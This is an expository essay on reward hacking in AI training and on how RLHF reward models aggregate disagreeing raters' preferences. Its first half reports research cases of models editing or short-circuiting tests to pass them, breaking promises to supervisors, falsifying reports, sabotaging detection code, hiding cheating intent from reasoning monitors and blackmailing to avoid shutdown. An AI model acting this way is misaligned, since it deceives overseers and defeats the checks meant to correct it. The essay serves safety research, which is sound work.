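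In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems. They describe such cases as meeting a task's literal requirements without doing what its designers wanted. For instance, a home robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter could hide things under tables and in the wrong cupboards.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave a formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Let $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy $\pi$ under the reward people really care about, and $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ its expected return under the proxy. The proxy is *hackable* if the agent has two available policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

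$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then increases the proxy return but reduces the true return. Their main theorem is that nearly every proxy is hackable if the agent may choose its actions with any probabilities. The exceptions are proxies that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, and trivial cases where either the proxy or the true reward gives every policy the same return.

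An invented example shows how demanding this is. Each day a robot can clean the kitchen, clean the hall or do nothing, and the true values of these options are 3, 2 and 0. The designer's proxy reward ranks them in the same order but gives the hall 1 instead of 2. A robot that cleans the hall every day earns an average proxy reward of 1 per day, while one that cleans the kitchen on half the days and does nothing on the others earns 1.5. The second robot scores higher on the proxy even though the true value of its work is lower, at 1.5 per day compared with 2 for the first.

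The proof is geometric. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so for each reward function, changing behaviour in one particular direction raises the return fastest. Unless this direction is the same for the proxy and true rewards, some small change of behaviour raises the proxy return and lowers the true one.

The theorem proves that some change of policy would raise the proxy and lower the true value, but training may never make that change. In the example, the best policy under either reward is to clean the kitchen every day, so a robot trained until it found the best policy would do no harm. Limiting the policies available to the agent also helps. If the robot could choose only among the three fixed routines, no switch between them would raise the proxy and lower the true value.

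Language models find such trades without being told to look for them. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training games, each with a loophole, such as a metric the model could inflate or a reward it could tamper with. Models often learned to exploit these loopholes. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists what current systems routinely do to score well, such as writing the expected test results directly into a program, training on the test set and playing down problems.

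### How a rare cheat becomes common

Suppose a language model in training uses one of two strategies in each attempt at a programming task. Honest coding passes the tests 20% of the time. Cheating, for example by making the program exit before the tests can fail, passes 90% of the time and never solves the task. Training makes each strategy's share of the attempts grow in proportion to its success, so if cheating has a share $s$ in one round, its share in the next is

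$$s' = \frac{0.9\,s}{0.9\,s + 0.2\,(1-s)}.$$

| Round | Attempts that cheat | Attempts that pass the tests | Attempts that solve the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 21% | 20% |
| 1 | 4% | 23% | 19% |
| 2 | 17% | 32% | 17% |
| 3 | 48% | 54% | 10% |
| 4 | 81% | 76% | 4% |

Each round multiplies the odds of cheating by $0.9/0.2 = 4.5$. Four rounds multiply them by about 410, which turns odds of 1 to 99 into about 4 to 1. Engineers who watched only the pass rate would think training was going very well.

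Biologists use the same rule, called replicator dynamics, to describe how types spread through a population. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) shows that several standard policy updates also become this rule as their steps get very small, and summarizes the rule as growing whatever is above average.

Cheating spreads faster when the honest work is harder. If honest coding passed 80% of the time, the odds of cheating would grow by a factor of only 1.125 per round, and cheating would reach 1.6% after four rounds. Poor checking therefore encourages cheating more on the hard tasks that a laboratory adds to stretch its model, and most on impossible tasks. The calculation leaves out that honest coding also improves with training, which reduces the advantage of cheating. It also can't show how cheating starts, because a strategy that the model never tries stays at zero.

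Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use a similar selection model to study when a faulty checker ruins training. This depends on $J$, the chance that the checker passes a right answer minus the chance that it passes a wrong one. If $J$ is positive, the checker's errors only slow learning down. If $J$ is zero, training changes nothing, and if it is negative, wrong answers come to dominate.

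That result is reassuring about random errors, but cheating produces systematic ones. If the tests in the example pass every correct program and fail every honest mistake, the only wrong answers they pass are those that cheat. At the start these are about 1% of wrong answers, so $J$ is nearly 0.99. Cheating still takes over, because the tests' few errors all reward one strategy that the model can learn to repeat.

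### Whether agents come to pursue reward

This calculation doesn't require the model to want a high score. Alex Turner made the general point in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). In a policy gradient update, the reward scales the change to the parameters, and the agent need not observe the reward or have any concept of it. Reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action, and those may be about coins, litter or positions on a board rather than reward.

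On this view, an agent trained with reward won't necessarily value reward. The boat circled the lagoon because training had reinforced circling, and an agent with no idea that scores exist could behave the same way. Turner adds that an agent that already cares about something else has a reason not to take over its reward signal, because doing so would change what the agent cares about.

This shows that reward-seeking does not follow automatically from training on reward. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, think training might still select for it. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), they reason that training strengthens a pattern of thought to the extent that it leads to behaviour that training reinforces. One possible pattern is to favour whatever the model expects to earn reward. The boat could not have had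 this pattern, but a language model could, because it has read about tests and graders in pretraining and can guess what they check.

The essay *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that reward-seeking becomes more likely as training becomes more varied. A simpler calculation with invented numbers illustrates the argument. Suppose a habit that helps in only one environment, such as a trick for one kind of test, grows by a factor of 1.5 each time that environment comes up. A general tendency to work out what the grader rewards grows by a factor of only 1.1, but in every environment.

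If 100 rounds are split evenly between two environments, each habit has 50 turns and grows about 640 million times stronger, while the general tendency grows about 14,000 times stronger. If the 100 rounds are split among 20 environments, each habit has five turns and grows less than eight times stronger. The general tendency grows as much as before, so it ends up stronger than each habit even if it started a thousand times weaker.

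Training favours any trait that earns reward across all tasks, including careful reading and trying to do what the user asked. Reward-seeking scores better than trying to do what the user asked only where the grader and the user disagree, which is where the reward is already a poor proxy. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly concedes that reward-seeking is one of a family of motives that training would favour about equally. When two motives always earn the same reward, selection does not change their relative shares. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* therefore focuses on the model's state before heavy reinforcement learning begins.

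### A test on OpenAI's o3

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for reward-seeking in a real training run. They define it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that serves its users looks the same as one that serves its grader when the grader rewards what users want, so the researchers made the two conflict.

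Researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. According to the documents, the grader rewards one coding style, say single quotation marks, while OpenAI's leadership wants double ones. They trained another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The copies should behave the same if the model gives both parties equal weight, so any difference between them shows whose preference the model favors. The researchers used training to instill these beliefs because a capable model may treat a preference stated in its prompt as a test.

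To check the method, they trained one model to please users, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. The measurement usually identified the right party. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

They then applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, saved during a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's lean towards the grader grew as training went on, whether the grader was in conflict with users, the leadership, or fictional EU coding laws that served as a control. The model's leanings changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

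Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could then complete its task only by using that tool.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, so the planted belief did not create that rate. More strikingly, the model broke its promise only 9% of the time when the documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished and a grader that rewarded honesty. Its honesty depended heavily on who it thought was scoring it. The same pattern appeared in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

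Redwood Research also supplied two models that it had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues ran the coding-style comparison on both. The average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points for a version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, against 33 for the original model, and 15 points for a version of Kimi K2.5, against 2 for the original. None of the planted documents mentioned editing tests, which suggests that these models had learned something broader than how to cheat by editing test files.

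The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short coding tasks. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two. Fine-tuning on invented documents may also have changed the models in ways nobody checked.

Still, these results are hard to explain if language models learn only local habits. Højmark and colleagues cite further evidence from Anthropic, whose researchers found an internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5. Steering the model against that representation changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so part of its score apparently depended on representing the grader.

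Turner's main point still holds, because training had to produce this tendency and an early checkpoint showed much less of it. The experiments also don't show that the models ultimately value reward. A model might seek its grader's approval as an end in itself, or to avoid modification and protect some other aim, and the measurement cannot distinguish these motives.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for studying the selection process. It separates the pressures that change how common a trait becomes during training, and the researchers verified it on several training set-ups. Such measurements could help test the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. If it does, laboratories face an awkward choice, because He and colleagues found that adding environments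 was also the most efficient way to make agents better at their tasks.

### How learned behaviour spreads

Training a model to behave badly on one narrow task can change its behaviour far outside that task, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts the original case, in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code and it began suggesting that bored users try expired medicines.

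Anthropic looked for the same effect from reward hacking. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a pretrained model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in exploitable coding environments taken from Anthropic's real training. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also started to reason about deceiving its developers and to cooperate with malicious requests. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it attempted sabotage 12% of the time. Ordinary RLHF then made the model behave well in conversations, but much of the bad behaviour persisted when it acted as an agent.

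A later Anthropic study found that bad behavior spread less widely. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, Richard Qi and colleagues (August 2026) trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find. The resulting model cheated on all sorts of graded tasks. On tasks unrelated to hacking or grading, it was no worse than the normal model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. That changed when the researchers told it that it would be graded and put a visible grader in its environment.

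The two studies used different models and training, so they don't directly contradict each other. The later result fits what Højmark and colleagues measured, a tendency to serve the grader when there is one. This tendency is less worrying than general malice, but only to the extent that dangerous situations don't look like graded tasks. An agent working in a company's software may well encounter tests, scores and checklists everywhere.

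Traits can also spread by accident. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies traits that the reward does not target but that become more common anyway. It tracks them with the Price equation, from evolutionary biology. If attempts pass on their traits unchanged, the equation says that the average level of a trait $z$ changes in one round by

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}},$$

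where $w$ is an attempt's success, $\bar{w}$ is the average success and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the trait and success tend to occur together. A trait need not contribute to success in order to spread. In the cheating example, suppose half of the cheating attempts end with a cheerful summary and only a tenth of the honest ones do. No test looks at the summaries, but after four rounds their share has risen from 10% to 42%.

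Good behaviour can also spread beyond the scenarios used in training. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI added a small set of realistic scenarios to an ordinary reinforcement learning mixture. The scenarios tested for traits such as truthfulness, humility about what the model knows, and concern for people's well-being. The resulting model outperformed one trained with the same amount of computation but without the added data on 44 of 53 alignment evaluations, which were built independently of the training data. The average improvement over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points.

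The improvement extended to subjects the training didn't cover. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, training on health scenarios alone improved results on reward hacking and deception, and training without health or science data improved results on health. Hostile prompts and harmful fine-tuning also undid less of the good behaviour than in the comparison model.

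The breadth is impressive, but many of the evaluations measure related things, so 44 of 53 is weaker evidence than 44 independent successes would be. Højmark and colleagues raise a more basic problem with any such result. A model can score well on an alignment test because it has become more honest, or because it seeks reward, recognises the test and gives the answers it expects the grader to favour. Planting different beliefs about the grader in both of OpenAI's models would help distinguish between these explanations.

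### Defences and their limits

The most direct defence is to fix the tasks and catch cheating. In the selection model, if reviewers catch half of all cheating and give it no reward, cheating still succeeds 45% of the time and grows to 21% of attempts after four rounds. To stop its growth, reviewers have to catch more than 78% of it, because only then does cheating succeed less often than honest work.

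Even a much higher catch rate may not be enough, because training selects for the cheats that reviewers miss. Suppose reviewers catch every crude cheat but never catch a subtle kind that initially makes up one cheat in a hundred. They catch 99% of cheating at first, but if the subtle kind starts at one attempt in 10,000, it reaches 79% of attempts after seven rounds. Laboratories therefore combine several kinds of check, as Xiaomi did in training *MiMo-V2.6*, and have to keep looking for new cheats throughout the run.

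Reviewers can also examine how the model reached its answer. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes a method that the start-up Goodfire published in November 2026. Its researchers gave models mathematical puzzles and a file of the answers, and told them not to open the file. With ordinary rewards, the models learned to open it almost every time. Goodfire then used a *probe*, a small model that detects a concept in a larger model's internal activity, to penalise attempts in which the concept of reward hacking seemed to be present. The company says this sharply reduces cheating, but it has tried the method only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems.

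If a probe helps to set the reward, it becomes part of the proxy, and a model might learn to cheat without triggering it. Something similar has happened with written reasoning. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model penalised for writing down its intention to cheat learned to leave the intention out and kept cheating.

Developers who expect some cheating during training can use *inoculation prompting* to keep it from spreading to other behaviour. They add an instruction saying that exploiting the tests is acceptable in this task, which makes the model less likely to associate cheating with disobedience. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, the model cheated as much as before, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Højmark and colleagues caution that the technique can still lead to undesirable behaviour elsewhere. They cite *Conditional Misalignment* (2026),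 by Dubiński and colleagues, which found that common remedies can hide the problem until something in the context triggers it.

Punishing bad behaviour when it appears has a similar weakness. A model that tracks its grader may learn only that graders check for this behaviour in this setting. It would then know more about graders but be just as willing to serve them over its developers. Højmark and colleagues suggest measuring how strongly the model favours the grader throughout training, since a sudden rise might warn developers that they are rewarding something they did not intend. However, their method needed a lot of adjustment before it worked, and a more capable model might notice that its beliefs had been planted.

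If two motives earn the same reward, developers could also strengthen the better one before reinforcement learning starts. Chloe Li and colleagues first trained models on documents that explained the values behind a developer's rules, then on examples of the behaviour. In scenarios where an agent learned that it would soon be shut down, the rate of harmful actions such as blackmail fell from 54% to 7% for one model and from 68% to 5% for another, according to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why those*. The researchers have not yet tested whether the effect survives reinforcement learning.

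## Whose judgements the reward represents

RLHF turns many people's choices between pairs of answers into one score for each answer. Where people disagree, the method has to favour some of them over others. Developers rarely choose the rule for doing this. It follows from the formula used to fit the reward model, and it matches a voting system that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in eighteenth-century France.

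### Fitting a score to people's choices

Most reward models rest on the *Bradley–Terry model*, which turns the gap between two rewards into the probability of a choice:

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)}+e^{r(y')}}.$$

Here $y \succ y'$ means that a rater prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$, and $r$ is the reward. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training then looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising

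$$\sum \log\Big(1+\exp\big(-[\,r(y^{+})-r(y^{-})\,]\big)\Big),$$

where $y^{+}$ is the answer the rater chose and $y^{-}$ the one the rater rejected. A comparison adds about 0.05 to this loss if the chosen answer leads by 3, and about 3.05 if it trails by 3.

Suppose 70% of raters choose one answer over another. If those are the only two answers to fit, their rewards differ by about 0.85. The difference is the same whether every rater wavers and would pick the more popular answer seven times in ten, or 70% firmly prefer it and 30% firmly prefer the other. The formula has a reward for each answer but no term for each rater, so it treats both cases as noisy readings of one shared truth. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, say the fitted reward belongs to a "mythical user", the one person whose tastes would best explain everybody's choices.

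### The voting rule inside the formula

The *Borda score* of an answer is the average chance that a rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that in the ideal case a fitted reward model ranks answers by Borda score. According to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the key identity behind this result already appears in Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on scoring tournaments.

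In the ideal case, developers have unlimited comparisons between randomly drawn pairs, and each answer's reward can take any value. Let $P(y \succ z)$ now be the actual share of raters who prefer $y$ to $z$. The loss is then

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z}\big[P(y\succ z)\,\log \sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big].$$

Raising $r(y)$ slightly changes the loss from each pair $y, z$ in proportion to $\sigma(r(y)-r(z)) - P(y\succ z)$, the predicted share minus the actual one. At the minimum these differences average to zero, so for every answer $y$

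$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(y\succ z)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the Borda score of $y$. The left-hand side is $f(r(y))$, where $f(t)=\mathbb{E}_z[\sigma(t-r(z))]$ is strictly increasing and is the same function for every answer. So one answer has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

For example, suppose 55% of raters rank answer A over B over C, and 45% rank B over C over A.

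| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 | 0 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 | 0.53 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 | −0.99 |

B gets the highest reward although a majority of raters prefer A to B. The fitted rewards predict that 63% of raters would choose B over A, but only 45% do. Three scores can't reproduce all three pairwise percentages, and B's score is pulled up because every rater prefers B to C.

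If the developers delete C from the data, A wins with 55%. A also wins if they keep C but replace each comparison with its majority vote before fitting, because A then beats both others. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects take majority votes first, which turns the Borda rule into *Copeland's rule*, a ranking by the number of head-to-head majorities won.

The winner therefore changes with steps that an engineer might describe as cleaning the data, even though the raters' opinions stay the same. Choosing the loss function is another such step. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) show in *Differential Voting* that other losses implement other voting rules, so a developer could choose the rule deliberately.

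B is not obviously the wrong winner. Every rater ranks it first or second, while 45% rank A last. Borda's rule rewards broad acceptability, which its defenders see as a good way to reach a compromise. Critics reply that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

### Duplicates, shared parameters and cycles

The Borda score depends on which alternatives are in the pool. Language models produce many versions of the same answer, and the number of versions can decide which answer wins. Suppose raters compare three descriptions of Paris, about romance, art and food, and 60% prefer romance to art, 65% prefer art to food, and romance and food tie. Romance has the top score at 0.55, ahead of art at 0.525. Suppose a second, almost identical description of the food is then added, and raters judge it just as they judged the first. Their preferences haven't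 changed, but art rises to 0.567 and overtakes romance, which falls to 0.533.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) produced such a reversal with a real reward model. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and play three types of rater, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. Descriptions of romance earned the highest average reward with the original data, but descriptions of art did after the researchers added near-duplicate descriptions.

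Their remedy weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closest to it, so that near-duplicates split one weight between them. With these weights, the rewards in the Paris experiment hardly changed. Somebody still has to decide when two answers count as close, and the method's guarantee assumes that raters are nearly indifferent between near-duplicates. The method would not restore A in the earlier example if C were a clumsy paraphrase of B that everyone ranked just below B. Procaccia and colleagues also caution that their experiment does not show how common the problem is in practice.

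Real reward models also differ from the ideal case because they score every answer with the same parameters, so a change that fits one comparison better also moves thousands of other scores. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem about reward models that add up fixed features of an answer. Such a model can score one answer below another even when every rater prefers the lower-scored one. This can happen because training favours the comparisons that weigh most in the total loss, and these may not include a pair on which all raters agree.

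Some sets of opinions do not fit any score. If three equal groups of raters rank the answers A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, then two thirds of the raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, although each rater's ranking is consistent. To match these shares, A's reward would have to be 0.69 higher than B's, B's 0.69 higher than C's, and C's 0.69 higher than A's, which is impossible.

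Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, found that a more detailed reward model can make this worse. A crude model misses real differences between answers because it treats many of them as the same, while a finer model distinguishes them but exposes more preference cycles that no score can fit. On datasets about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

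### What comparisons leave out

A comparison records which answer someone prefers, but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay. Suppose including this information lowers utility by one unit for each of the well-off 80% and raises it by 20 units for each of the others. Average utility would rise by 3.2 units, but four in five comparisons would favour answers without the information, so the chatbot would learn to leave it out.

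A better fitting method can't fully solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons can't always show which answer has the higher average benefit. If people sometimes choose at random, and do so more often when they care less, we can infer a little from their choices about how strongly they feel. To measure how much this helps, Gölz and colleagues use a training method's *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit the method delivers.

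In their model each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each user, and a number $\eta$ sets how closely choices follow those values. If each person supplies one comparison, the distortion of every method is at least

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}.$$

At $\eta = 5$, a person who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 picks the better one 99% of the time. The bound is then about 2.5, so for some populations even the best method delivers only about 40% of the available benefit. For large $\eta$, the worst case for standard RLHF is at least about twice as bad, and it can get exponentially worse as $\eta$ grows if training must also keep the policy close to a reference model, as the KL penalty does. These figures are for the least favourable populations, and ordinary ones may lose much less.

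Asking better questions helps more than changing the formula. Halpern and colleagues note that one comparison per person is not enough to distinguish a population in which nobody cares from one split evenly between two groups with strong opposing preferences. Under some conditions, two comparisons per person are enough. How long someone takes to answer may also show how strongly they feel.

### Raters who answer strategically

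Under Borda's rule, people can gain by misreporting what they think. In the three-answer example, A loses to B because the 55% who favour A honestly say that B is better than C. If they all claim to rank C above B, B's score drops from 0.725 to 0.45 and A wins. A still wins if only slightly more than 35% of all raters misreport in this way.

A single rater can sometimes do great damage by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a method designed for raters with diverse preferences. In the worst case, a rater who disagrees with everyone else pretends to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody, and the learned policy goes from the best possible result to an almost worthless one. The paper also shows that another such method, which protects the worst-off, can be manipulated.

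A method is *strategyproof* if no rater can gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ raters, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as $1/k$ of the achievable average benefit. This is because a classic theorem about voting implies that such a method must either always follow one particular rater or always choose between the same two options.

One proposal is to settle for a method under which raters gain very little by lying. The method estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median on each feature. Suppose three people want answers of 100, 200 and 300 words. If the system averages their requests, the third can get 300 words by asking for 600. If it takes the median, the answer stays at 200 words however much the third person exaggerates. The guarantee requires plenty of varied data from each rater and a policy that can adjust each feature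 independently of the others, which is difficult for a language model.

All of this is theory about what raters could do. Someone paid to label a few hundred pairs has little reason to do it, but a campaign group that answers an open call for feedback might have a strong one.

### How far people really disagree

These problems matter less when people agree, and on many tasks they largely do. Hardly anyone prefers an answer that gives the wrong date or ignores the question. Halpern and colleagues accept that reward models have worked well in such cases. If everyone has the same favourite, the Borda rule and the majority rule both choose it. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that even when people disagree, the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if the disagreement is random and has the same spread for every answer, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

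Some disagreement between raters is noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Two people with identical tastes and this level of consistency would also agree only about 68% of the time, so much of the disagreement in a dataset may have nothing to do with values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some raters don't even have a preference until someone asks for one.

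There is also some evidence of agreement between groups. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) gathered about 23,000 judgements on which of two actions was better in a scenario. Raters of different ages and genders were about equally inclined to choose actions that showed a given trait. But most of them lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, so the result does not show whether people elsewhere would agree. Equal averages can also hide disagreement, since two groups may choose the bold action equally often but in different scenarios.

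Other work found that the choice of raters does matter. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) trained models on 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people, varying the demographics of the raters as well as technical choices such as the rating scale and the treatment of disagreement. Both changed how the models behaved. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research in which majority voting left some social groups under-represented in the final labels. It also points out that when several answers to a prompt are acceptable, choosing one winner creates a conflict that the raters never had.

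Rating teams can be quite unlike the public. *HPSv3* (2025), which introduces a reward model for images, reports that 56% of its raters were women and 89% were between 18 and 40. It presents this as an advantage because young raters know current fashions. That may be right for a system that generates fashionable pictures, but it would be a poor reason to let the same team decide how a chatbot should talk to pensioners about their savings.

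Even raters with the same values will disagree if they have different instructions. In a public Anthropic dataset, some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful reply above the safe one 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the model trained on harmlessness and 25% for the model trained on both.

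They then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer. The range is wide where the raters' standards conflict. Judging each answer by the low end of its range cut the 25% to 13%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions about helpfulness by two percentage points. The method doesn't need a record of who followed which instruction.

### Other ways to combine judgements

Researchers have proposed several replacements for the single pooled reward. The table applies them to the 55% who rank A–B–C and the 45% who rank B–C–A.

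| Method | What it favours | Result in the example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | Broad acceptability | B for everyone | The result depends on which alternatives are in the pool |
| Separate reward models | Each group's own view | A for one group, B for the other | Somebody must define the groups and decide which model to use when |
| Protecting the worst-off group | The group that benefits least | B for everyone, if a first choice is worth 2, a second 1 and a last 0 | A tiny group can outweigh everybody else |
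| Nash learning | Answers that win head-to-head votes | A for everyone | 45% always get their last choice |
| Proportional methods | Each group's first choice, according to its size | A 55% of the time, B 45% | The answer a user gets depends on chance |
| Personalisation | The individual user | Each user's own favourite | There is little data on each person, and existing views may harden |

*Nash learning* skips the reward and works with the comparisons directly. It treats training as a game between two policies and looks for

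$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

the policy that does best against its most dangerous rival when raters compare their answers. If one answer beats every other in a majority vote, the policy always gives that answer. In the cycle of three equal groups it gives each answer a third of the time, so it doesn't have to break the cycle arbitrarily. Gölz and colleagues prove that for large $\eta$ its distortion is essentially the lowest possible, about half of $\eta$, and that this still holds when training must keep the policy close to a reference model.

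Nash learning can still ignore nearly half the population. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that if 51% of raters prefer A to B, both Nash learning and RLHF without a KL penalty choose A every time. If that share falls by two percentage points, both choose B every time. They propose a policy that gives each answer roughly as often as people rank it first.

Anonymous comparisons don't always reveal those shares. A group's share cannot exceed the lowest percentage its favourite gets against any rival. In the running example, this limits A's supporters to 55%, B's to 45% and C's to zero. The shares must add up to 100%, so each group's share equals its limit. But suppose every pair of answers splits 50–50. Half the raters may rank A–B–C and the other half C–B–A, so that B is nobody's favourite. Alternatively, half may rank A–C–B and the other half B–C–A, which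 makes B the favourite of half the raters. Both cases produce the same comparisons, so Kim and colleagues estimate the range of possible shares and choose a policy that suits the whole range. Their method also counts only first choices, so it would not have helped a compromise such as B if nobody had ranked it first.

Proportional choice discourages lying. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, analyse its simplest form, in which the system draws one person at random and does what that person wants. A lie could affect the result only when the liar is drawn, and then the liar would get a result they like less. The system also follows fringe views in proportion to how many people hold them, which may be acceptable for the tone of a poem but not for advice on a drug dose.

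Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a softer way to protect those who lose out when a decision affects many people at once. The designer maximises average benefit but limits how much harm any person or group may suffer. They tested such rules on real preferences about who should receive donated kidneys and where a charity should send food.

Decisions like these also show where personalisation stops. A chatbot can be brief with one user and chatty with another, but a kidney can go to only one patient. Where personalisation does suit the task, fitting a whole reward model to each user would take far too much data. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a method that learns a few reward components from everybody, say one for brevity and one for warmth, and then gives each user $n$ their own mixture:

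$$r_n(y) = \sum_{k} w_{n,k}\,v_k(y).$$

Here $v_k$ is a shared component and $w_{n,k}$ is how much user $n$ cares about it. The system only has to learn a few weights for each new user, and a handful of comparisons may be enough. Halpern and colleagues warn that tailoring every answer to the user could narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think, so some researchers want to limit such tailoring.

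### When an AI judge applies written rules

Developers can also have a language model do most of the judging instead of people. They write down principles or a *rubric*, which *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines as a set of criteria for a given prompt, and the model scores each answer against them to produce the reward. Like RLHF, this works for tasks that no program can check, but it also lets developers see which criteria an answer failed.

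*Autorubric* (2026) gives a small example. Experts had written about seven yes-or-no criteria for each of 402 prompts containing complicated instructions, and the researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model using scores based on those criteria. On the 81 prompts they held back, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30. The answers also became a third shorter. Since the researchers used the same 81 prompts to choose the best version of the model, the real gain may be somewhat smaller.

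A rubric removes the disagreement between raters from the data, but the people who wrote it settled that disagreement when they chose the criteria, whether or not they consulted the public. Halpern and colleagues observe that a list of principles is itself the product of combining people's preferences, and that principles conflict. If frankness and kindness are both criteria, the judge has to decide which matters more when someone shares a bad first novel.

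Near-duplicate criteria are also a problem for weighting. If a rubric gives equal marks for being clear, easy to follow and correct, clarity gets two thirds of the total. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) therefore filters out redundant criteria and reduces the weight of those whose scores tend to rise and fall together.

The judge's own biases also affect the reward. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score as the true quality of the answer plus a bias plus random error. The bias might favour long answers, flattery or statements that the answer is correct. As with a program that checks answers, the bias is more dangerous than the random error because training can steadily increase it.

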